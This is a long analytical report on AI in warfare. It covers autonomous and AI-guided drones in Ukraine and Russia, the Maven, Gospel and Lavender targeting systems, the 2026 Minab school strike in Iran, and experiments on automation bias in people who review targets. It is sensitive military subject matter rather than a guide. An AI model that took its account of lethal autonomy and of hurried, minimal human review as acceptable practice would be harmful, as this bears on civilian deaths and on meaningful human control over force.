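The farther from the target the pilot can lock on, the longer such a drone can fly alone. Early versions of Underdog, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, could take over for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 later ones could do so for 2,000 metres. At an illustrative speed of 25 metres a second, that raises the time alone from 16 seconds to 80. In 80 seconds, someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 120 metres, enough to reach a parked truck from the next street.

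While the link works, the pilot can call off the attack. NORDA's test pilot did so repeatedly when his unarmed drone chased a colleague's car across farmland. But the system is meant for when the link fails, and then nobody can stop the attack. A longer lock-on distance therefore protects the attack better against jamming but also lengthens the period in which a mistake is irreversible. The farmland test was also easy because the car was alone and in plain view. In traffic, a drone could conceivably switch from the marked vehicle to a similar one beside it and hit a vehicle that nobody had chosen.

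An operator who steers a drone by hand does not necessarily choose its target, either. Ukraine's Lyutyi is a long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. When CSIS wrote about it, its operators mostly flew the final approach themselves. One of them said he usually receives a 15-to-20-page file describing the target and setting out the mission minute by minute, and that he does not know the people who write it. He has more control over the final approach than Lipa had, but much less say in what the drone attacks.

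### Hit rates with and without automatic guidance

The most quoted figures come from CSIS. The last column of the table shows the average number of drones needed for one success, if each attempt has the same chance.

| | Attacks that succeed | Drones per success |
|---|---|---|
| Small, cheap drones flown by hand | 10–15% | 6.7–10 |
| The same, with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| CSIS's general figure without automatic guidance | 10–20% | 5–10 |
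| CSIS's general figure with it | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

Front-line operators supplied the figures in the first two rows. The other two come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting a large difference. They are estimates, not results from a trial that compared similar crews attacking similar targets with and without guidance.

The benefit of guidance also depends on the pilot's skill. Guidance makes an average pilot roughly five to eight times as likely to succeed, but a highly skilled pilot only about one and a half to three times as likely. Even the lower figures may overstate the benefit, because technicians and an officer in a Ukrainian brigade told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The two claims can both be true if guidance helps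 skilled pilots when their signal is jammed but is less accurate than they are when it is clear.

"Success" is also loosely defined. CSIS explains that crews expect a guided drone to hit within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily at its weakest point. The hit rate doesn't measure whether the object was the right one to attack, so a drone that hit a civilian van would presumably raise the rate.

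### The drone suggests an object

Recognition software searches the drone's video for things that look like the targets it has learned, such as tanks or artillery, and marks them on the pilot's screen. According to CSIS, its recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. A delighted Ukrainian soldier, quoted by Vasyl Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda, said the AI puts a square around a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not even see it.

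In this arrangement, the pilot still picks the object to attack, but from the candidates the software offers. If the soldier's description is accurate, the pilot may also have to decide whether to trust the software without being able to check what is in the square. Flying closer would give a better view but would also bring the drone nearer to any jammers protecting the target, so the pilot has a reason to accept the suggestion early.

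How far a pilot should trust a square depends on how often the software is wrong, and the evidence from CSIS is mixed. It reports that decoys such as inflatable tanks confuse recognition software as well as people, but also that AI counters decoys that fool the human eye. Perhaps each is true of different decoys, in which case a pilot would need to know which ones fool the software.

In early 2025 this software did basic recognition and tracking but did not yet rank targets for pilots. CSIS's presentation *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* lists helping operators recognise objects and lock on as one of the two main uses of AI on small drones. The same drone can have both uses, so counts of "AI drones" do not distinguish pilots who accepted a suggestion from pilots who found the target unaided.

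### The drone searches without a link

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a one-off Ukrainian test from two years earlier. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

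The claim that fully autonomous drones have killed people in Ukraine came from a manufacturer, so Small Wars Journal overstated the evidence in June when it wrote that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the deaths. The journal's August article, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), attributes the account to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The August article also says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with the guidance modules its front-line units use every day.

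If the account is right, people chose little more than an area. "Everything" is about the broadest target profile possible, broader than the Harpy's library of radar signals. Whether using it was acceptable would depend entirely on what the people who launched the drones knew about who was in the area.

There is more physical evidence about Russian drones. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts and officials believe the drones chose their own targets. The drones had cameras but no antennas to receive an operator's commands, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. Investigators who examined the software said it showed which kinds of object the drone had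 been trained to recognise and attack. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, but its article does not show the one that killed the three civilians.

The missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering the drone, which is also true of a satellite-guided bomb. Whether the drone selected a target depends on its software, and the only public account of that software comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war.

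On one account, someone set the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where it picked an object to attack, such as a propane tank. If so, a person had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the three people killed would have been in great danger whichever tank the drone chose. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that some analysts nevertheless took the attack to mean that machines now determine what counts as a legitimate target. Under the American definition, it is debatable whether the drone selected a target or only an aim point within one. The answer to who chose the target would change if the drone could also have attacked a matching tank elsewhere on its route.

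Other cases fall between following a marked object and searching alone. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, said in 2025 that it had trained software to look for a stationary target such as an oil-storage tank and hit it without a pilot. Ukraine also said that drones that struck Russian aircraft used AI to find their targets if they lost their signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. If the enemy jams the signal to a drone like that, the machine could pick the particular aircraft instead of a person.

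### How common is each?

Automatic guidance for the last stage of an attack has become much more common in about two years. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of that year's total of nearly two million, CSIS reports. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider. By the end of 2025, NORDA Dynamics alone had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 Underdog modules, equivalent to 2.5 per cent of the drones made in 2024, according to The New York Times. The Bumblebee's manufacturer claimed in a pamphlet that it had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and pilots spoke of thousands more. But the newspaper found that drones under full human control were still far more abundant and caused most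 battlefield wounds.

Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that strike well behind the front. An unnamed defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of one fixed-wing type, the Hornet, in the three months to September, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Ukrainian defence ministry claimed 200,218 successful drone strikes of all kinds in June alone, the Kyiv Independent (2026) reported. Both figures come from one side in the war. At June's rate, there would be about 600,000 successful strikes in three months, and Hornets would account for at most about 1.7 per cent of them, even if every one hit something.

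The phrase "AI guidance and targeting" could describe any of the three arrangements. Janes lists the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (Wong, 2026) describes Ukraine's drones of this class as semi-autonomous. If Wong is right about how crews use them, people still choose the targets in most of these strikes.

For Russia, there are findings from wreckage but no comparable totals. Conflict Armament Research, which examines captured weapons, has found AI-enhanced Russian drones. Earlier Russian claims deserve caution. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* found no confirmation that Russia added AI to the Lancet in 2023 other than promotional videos and Russian media reports. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing drones that pick their own targets in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Kryzhanivska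 (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, but does not say that the drones used against Kyiv did so.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea of systems that select targets independently. Nobody had reported deaths from them by late August. Meduza wrote that, as of that month, the Russian and Ukrainian armies had used machine vision at scale only to follow a target that an operator had already chosen.

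### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

Armies put jammers on or near the things they most want to protect, so jamming is often worst close to the target, and the pilot is then likely to lose the drone in the last seconds. Hills and buildings also block the signal as a drone descends, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces has said that friendly jamming often interferes too. A pilot in the Kharkiv region who hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away said he would never have reached it without automatic help, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relays a Reuters report.

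The machine does not have to choose the target if the pilot can see it and mark it before the link fails. If the link fails earlier, the pilot cannot mark a target, and the army faces the dilemma that Scharre predicted in 2014. That dilemma may be getting worse. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press that a shrinking share of drones hit their targets and that he expects pilots at the front will soon have no connection to their drones.

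Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets the pilot keep control until impact. The US Army War College's War Room (2025) notes that countermeasures to the cables were already in development. Jamming makes it harder to keep a person in control, but armies still choose which drawbacks to accept.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is another reason to automate its drones. Russia has many more soldiers, and CSIS describes replacing people on the battlefield as the Ukrainian military's central aim. Flying a small attack drone by hand takes long practice, and the picture may reach the pilot two or three seconds late. Soldiers can learn to use a drone with automatic features in between 30 minutes and a day. This lets more soldiers become pilots, but someone still has to fly each drone to the area and mark an object. For one person to send out ten drones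 at once, the software has to do some of the searching and choosing as well.

Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are wary of autonomous drones because they might mistake friendly troops for the enemy. The two sides' uniforms and vehicles can look much alike from above, so soldiers who release such a drone near their own lines may be the first to suffer from its errors.

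### Groups of drones that divide the work

By 2025 Ukrainian units were using small groups of drones that coordinate the order and timing of their attacks among themselves after an officer has set the target. These groups fall short of what people usually mean by a swarm. In early 2025 CSIS found only small-scale experiments, and no swarm whose members communicate, decide and adapt together. Later that year The New York Times described software that lets pilots hand drones to one another or arrange them into a timed sequence of attacks, and called it a step towards computer-managed swarms.

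In a group of drones, a software agent (a program that turns an order into tasks and assigns them) takes over work that a human planner used to do. Whether it also chooses the targets depends on the order. Suppose a commander sends four drones against four particular trucks. The software can pair drones with trucks in 24 ways, but the targets are the same four trucks every time. Now suppose the order is to attack military trucks on a stretch of road during the next half hour, and ten trucks are on it. The drones could attack any of 210 sets of four, and the software chooses which one.

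A broader order has to state at least the area, the kind of target, the hours when the drones may attack, and the limits. Limits could include places to avoid, how many drones may attack one object, and when the group must request human input. The software handles whatever the order leaves open. It is easy to forget to limit the number of drones. A planner who estimated the harm from one warhead beside a house has not approved three, but a system built to ensure a hit might send a second and a third drone if the first missed.

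Sharing information can also multiply an error. If ten drones search independently and one mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, only that drone attacks the bus. But if it reports the bus to the others and the software assigns some of them to help, several may attack. A second drone with a better angle could also correct the first, if the group is designed to check before it attacks.

### American programmes

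The United States is reorganising to buy and use such weapons in large numbers. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put unmanned offensive and defensive systems under a single portfolio manager (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up, and each service will form its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

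The command is not operating yet. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for initial operations to begin by 1 October (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

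The weapons are at different stages. Ukraine has used thousands of Hornets, and the drone was demonstrated during a US Marine exercise in California in July 2026, but that does not show that US forces have fielded it. According to Small Wars Journal, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is meant to build legal and operational limits into its uncrewed aircraft from the outset, and current American concepts let AI detect, identify and rank targets while a person keeps the final decision to attack. The Directive is looser than these plans, since it requires only appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

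The new command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. The mission statement does not mention who will select targets, but its emphasis on scale matters because a force that wants many more drones than it has pilots will face the same pressure as Ukraine's forces to let each person direct several drones at once.

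## When software proposes a target and a person approves it, who has chosen?

A headquarters that is short of analysts can hand some of their work to software, as a drone unit that is short of pilots can. Such a decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon under any of the usual definitions, because a person must still approve the target and a crew must still attack it. Yet it may do more of the selecting than an autonomous weapon does. The Harpy performs only the last part of the selection, whereas targeting software can search records on a whole city and propose a building or a person that no analyst had considered.

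The value of a person's approval depends largely on the information they receive. That information differs a good deal between the American system Maven and the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender.

### Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Contractors trained software on drone and satellite imagery to mark objects such as vehicles. The software was first used in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place.

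Manson's book also revealed that Maven played a part in the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was pointed at his compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who survived, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

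The software correctly detected a vehicle. Nothing in Shabibi's account indicates that the software labelled it hostile, so the commander apparently made that judgment in the middle of a raid. Without the detection, the commander would probably never have had to make it. Software that finds more objects gives people more occasions to attack, but not necessarily more information about what they are attacking.

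Shabibi reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. The United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, so the timing does not show that Maven caused the increase.

The name now also covers Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of intelligence in one display and does much more than mark objects. The Decoder, citing The Washington Post and The Guardian, reports that in the 2026 war on Iran the system suggested hundreds of targets with their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance against similar targets, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, adds that Anthropic's language model Claude served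 as a further layer of reasoning within the system.

A reviewer who receives all this has a nearly complete case for an attack, rather than just a box drawn on a picture. The case covers work that NATO's procedure divides among intelligence staff, planners and lawyers. Separate staffs can catch one another's mistakes, but if the location, the ranking and the legal assessment all depend on the same record, an error in that record will affect all three, and they will still be consistent with one another.

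### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military wrote in November 2023 that it produces recommendations for an analyst, and that the aim is for these to match the analyst's own identification completely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet that year that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but Gospel produced 100 a day. At that rate, an analyst who used to look for targets would spend the day checking them instead.

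Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. According to them, the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. They said that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

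Abraham's sources said that, early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the software right about 90 per cent of the time. Commanders then let officers adopt its lists without examining why it had marked a particular person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The sources also said that commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, a limit set by people rather than by the software.

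If the error rate in the sample held for all 37,000, about 3,700 had only a loose connection to the armed groups or none. Checking that a target is male would catch some errors, such as a phone that had passed to a woman in the family, but not cases where the software had marked the wrong man.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

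That reply is mostly about what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both may be partly true. The denial that software identifies militants is harder to accept. The Guardian reported later that month that a colonel in Israel's signals intelligence unit had said in a 2023 talk that the unit used machine learning to find members of Hamas, though he too stressed that people made the decisions. The six officers' accounts are serious evidence because they are detailed and similar. But they cannot establish how common the 20-second review was across the army, and no outside investigator has examined the system or its records.

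### What a reviewer can check

| | What the software puts forward | What the reviewer can examine | What the reviewer has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's object detection | An object marked in an image | The same image | What the object is and whose it is |
| Gospel | A building or other structure | The intelligence connecting it to an armed group | What it is used for now, and who is inside |
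| Lavender, as the officers describe it | A person with a high score | The data behind the score, if there is time | Whether the person is a fighter |

An analyst can often tell by looking whether a marked object is a tank. A building's use is harder to see, and it changes. Membership of an armed group isn't visible in a photograph, so an analyst has to infer it from calls, contacts and movements. Doing that properly means repeating much of the work the software was supposed to save. A force under pressure to produce targets is therefore likely to skimp on checking the targets that need it most.

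If analysts work as the Israeli military says, they choose targets from the software's suggestions. The software still influences the result, because people it doesn't mark may never be reviewed, but an analyst chose each person on the final list.

If the officers' account is right, the software picked the individuals, and the human choices that mattered came earlier. Someone set the score above which a person counted as a target, and Abraham's sources said the number of people marked depended on that threshold. An officer who lowered it could therefore add thousands of names without considering any of them. Someone also chose the examples used to train the software. One source told Abraham that these examples included civil defence workers, which would have trained the software to treat people in similar jobs as militants.

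The Harpy's users specify the target profile themselves. With Lavender, on this account, people supplied only examples, and the software both worked out the pattern and found the people who fitted it. Lavender therefore did more of the selecting than the Harpy does, but it was not an autonomous weapon, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were attacked in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. The Washington Institute puts the American total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but that AI could do in seconds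 work that had taken hours or even days. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and check that it points to legitimate military targets.

Neither man said how long a review took, and the number of reviewers is not public. If 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock, they would have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 working minutes a day, or about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Keeping 20 people on duty in eight-hour shifts would take a staff of 60.

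| Reviewers always on duty | What they have to do in 24 hours | Time for each full review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Review 1,000 targets | 7 minutes |
| 20 | Review 1,000 targets | 29 minutes |
| 20 | Review 1,000 targets, with two people separately examining each | 14 minutes |
| 100 | Review 1,000 targets | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 20 | Recheck 800 prepared targets for 5 minutes each, and review 200 new ones | 2 hours 4 minutes |

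Earlier preparation affects the estimate as much as staffing does. Armed forces usually prepare the opening targets of a planned war well in advance, so reviewers may have spent weeks examining many of the thousand before the first day. A high number of strikes in 24 hours is therefore weak evidence of hurried review. The figures could also overstate the time spent on each target, because they count only the targets that were attacked. If reviewers rejected one proposal in five, they had to examine 1,250 to approve 1,000, which leaves 23 minutes for each.

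The pace later fell. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, or 84 minutes per target for the same 20 reviewers. But fewer of the later targets probably came from files that staff had prepared before the war, so each may have needed more work.

Reviewing quickly can save a force weeks. Twenty reviewers spending 20 seconds on each name could get through Lavender's 37,000 names in a little over ten hours, compared with about 37 days at 29 minutes each.

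Twenty seconds is too short for anyone to examine the evidence that a person belongs to an armed group, but a longer review does not show that anyone exercised judgment. A reviewer could spend the full 29 minutes carefully reading an inaccurate file and approve it with more confidence as a result, while another with a recent photograph of the site could see in one minute that the file was out of date. More useful evidence would be how often reviewers rejected or changed a proposal, and whether they consulted anything that the software had not already used. If they approved all of a thousand proposals, the software was either extraordinarily accurate or effectively unsupervised, and the length of the reviews would not show which.

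### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. There has been no final count.

Amnesty International concluded from video and missile remnants that the weapon was probably an American Tomahawk. Unlike the old anti-ship version, land-attack Tomahawks fly to a place that people have chosen. Amnesty also found that the attackers had struck the school individually, along with 12 structures in an adjacent compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. So the school was hit because someone, or some process, had put it on a target list, not because the missile picked it.

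The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that the site had once been part of the Guards' base and that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry said it had not yet established why the military used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. A person briefed on the preliminary intelligence told CBS News that American forces had not intentionally targeted the school and had possibly relied on old intelligence that still showed the area as part of a military installation.

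A more damaging account appeared in July. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it. The sources said this had contributed directly to the strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

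In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the compound. It also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission's conclusion about the point of impact is compatible with the leaks from the American inquiry, because a crew can aim precisely at a building that its headquarters wrongly believes to be a barracks.

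As of 26 November, the Pentagon had published no findings from its own inquiry, which it gave to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say he submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since (Egypt Independent). Lawmakers publicly demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the Pentagon would wait until after the November elections to release it.

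### Did AI cause the strike?

O'Connor notes that press reports citing American officials blame over-reliance on AI as well as the old intelligence and ignored warnings. In March, Central Command declined to tell reporters whether AI had played a role. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, published by Outlook India in September. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

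The published evidence shows that the military used Maven in the campaign that day, but not whether Maven proposed the school, ranked it, or merely displayed a record that people had entered years earlier. Such mistakes also happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and the director of the CIA told Congress that its databases did not reflect the embassy's move to a new site.

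If CNN's sources are right, the software's warnings were correct and officials disregarded them. That is nearly the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Automation bias could still have played a part if officials disregarded one program's alerts because they trusted another's recommendation, but nobody has reported that.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. When software prepares targets in seconds, a force can plan to attack a thousand in a day, and rechecking each site becomes the slow step that commanders are tempted to skip. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied how the military already works. That is plausible for Minab,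 but the date set for the war might have rushed commanders just as much without AI.

A lack of time on the day is a less likely explanation. The school was hit on the war's first morning, so staff had very probably put the building on a list before the war started and may have had weeks to review it. The 29-minute calculation hardly applies to it. They seem to have lacked a recent look at the site, or a rule requiring one before a target went on the list.

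After the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) said that militaries should not base targeting decisions solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations. The United States could probably claim to have met that standard in Minab because, by Cooper's account, a person approved every target. To find out whether that person chose the school or only passed it on, investigators would need to know what the file showed, how old its newest image was, and whether the alert reached the person who approved the strike.

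## How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

By the military's account, a person approved the school in Minab as a target, and the mistake went through. How much a person's approval protects anyone depends on how many errors reviewers catch:

mistaken strikes = proposals × share that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that reviewers miss

If software proposes 1,000 strikes and 10 per cent are wrong, reviewers who catch half the errors let 50 mistakes through, while those who catch nine in ten let 10 through.

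The formula leaves out the correct proposals that reviewers reject. A reviewer who decided by coin toss would also catch half the errors, but would reject half the correct proposals. The table assumes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals approved | Correct proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 450 |
| Catches half the errors, rejects 5% of correct proposals | 50 | 45 |
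| Catches nine in ten, rejects 5% | 10 | 45 |
| Catches nine in ten, rejects 30% | 10 | 270 |

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. A useful experiment therefore has to measure both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues this for workplace tests.

### Tests on cadets and soldiers

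In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

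In the easier rounds, the visible features were enough to determine the answer. When the AI's advice in these rounds was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, according to the study's statistical model. The study's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

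Even 8 per cent understates how many errors got through, because it counts only cadets who changed their minds, not those who had already made the same mistake as the AI. In untimed practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. If both groups were as accurate as in practice before they saw the AI's wrong advice, about 31 per cent of the cadets' final answers were wrong (23 per cent from the start, plus the 8 per cent who switched), and about 66 per cent of the public's. This rough estimate suggests that cadets let through more errors by misreading the aircraft themselves than by deferring to the machine.

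The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which looks too high. The advice was right only about half the time, so this would mean cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure probably includes rounds in which people kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

Cadets were almost twice as likely to switch when they were told that the adviser, whether AI or human, had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A mistaken official assurance that a system is well tested could therefore mislead trained users.

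The Israeli military personnel in another experiment were more wary of machines. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes the study, which Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of a real targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 people in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

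This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a recommendation because it comes from a machine. It is weaker evidence that they catch errors, since a reviewer can approve fewer proposals without getting better at telling good ones from bad. It also does not rule out the hurried approvals that officers described with Lavender, because reviewers in a study do not face pressure from a wartime headquarters that wants more targets.

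*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports an Australian experiment in which Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 video clips each. In every clip a stranger approached or walked past friendly soldiers, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a camera, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of recognition software, some of them wrong. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels made a detectable difference to the trainees' decisions, though with only 81 participants the experiment could have missed a small effect. The researchers' longer report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

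### When people cannot look again

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, got a very different result with a task that gave people little to check. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

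| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes. They could look at the image for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone, so extra time gave them no new evidence. Those who changed their answers had initially been less sure of those answers.

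By the rough estimate above, West Point cadets gave up only about one in nine of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. Training may explain some of the difference from Holbrook's participants, but the cadets could also check features against a guide. A targeting reviewer who sees only a score for a person has no features to check, and is in much the same position as those participants.

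Advice can also change judgments that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months, then asked them how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answers. When the adviser later recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot had about as much influence as the human. The study had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the result suggests that software that recommends how many civilian deaths to accept could also shift a commander's view.

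### The earlier experiments

Much of this research began with studies of cockpits. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator, following a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

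In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka writes that students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map on the same screen contradicted them. So it is not enough for the evidence to be available. These students were busy with the joystick, and many evidently did not look at the gauges or map.

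The missed announcements have a close parallel in targeting, where someone who relies on software to flag protected sites may assume that an unflagged building is safe to attack. The West Point experiment could not test for this, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

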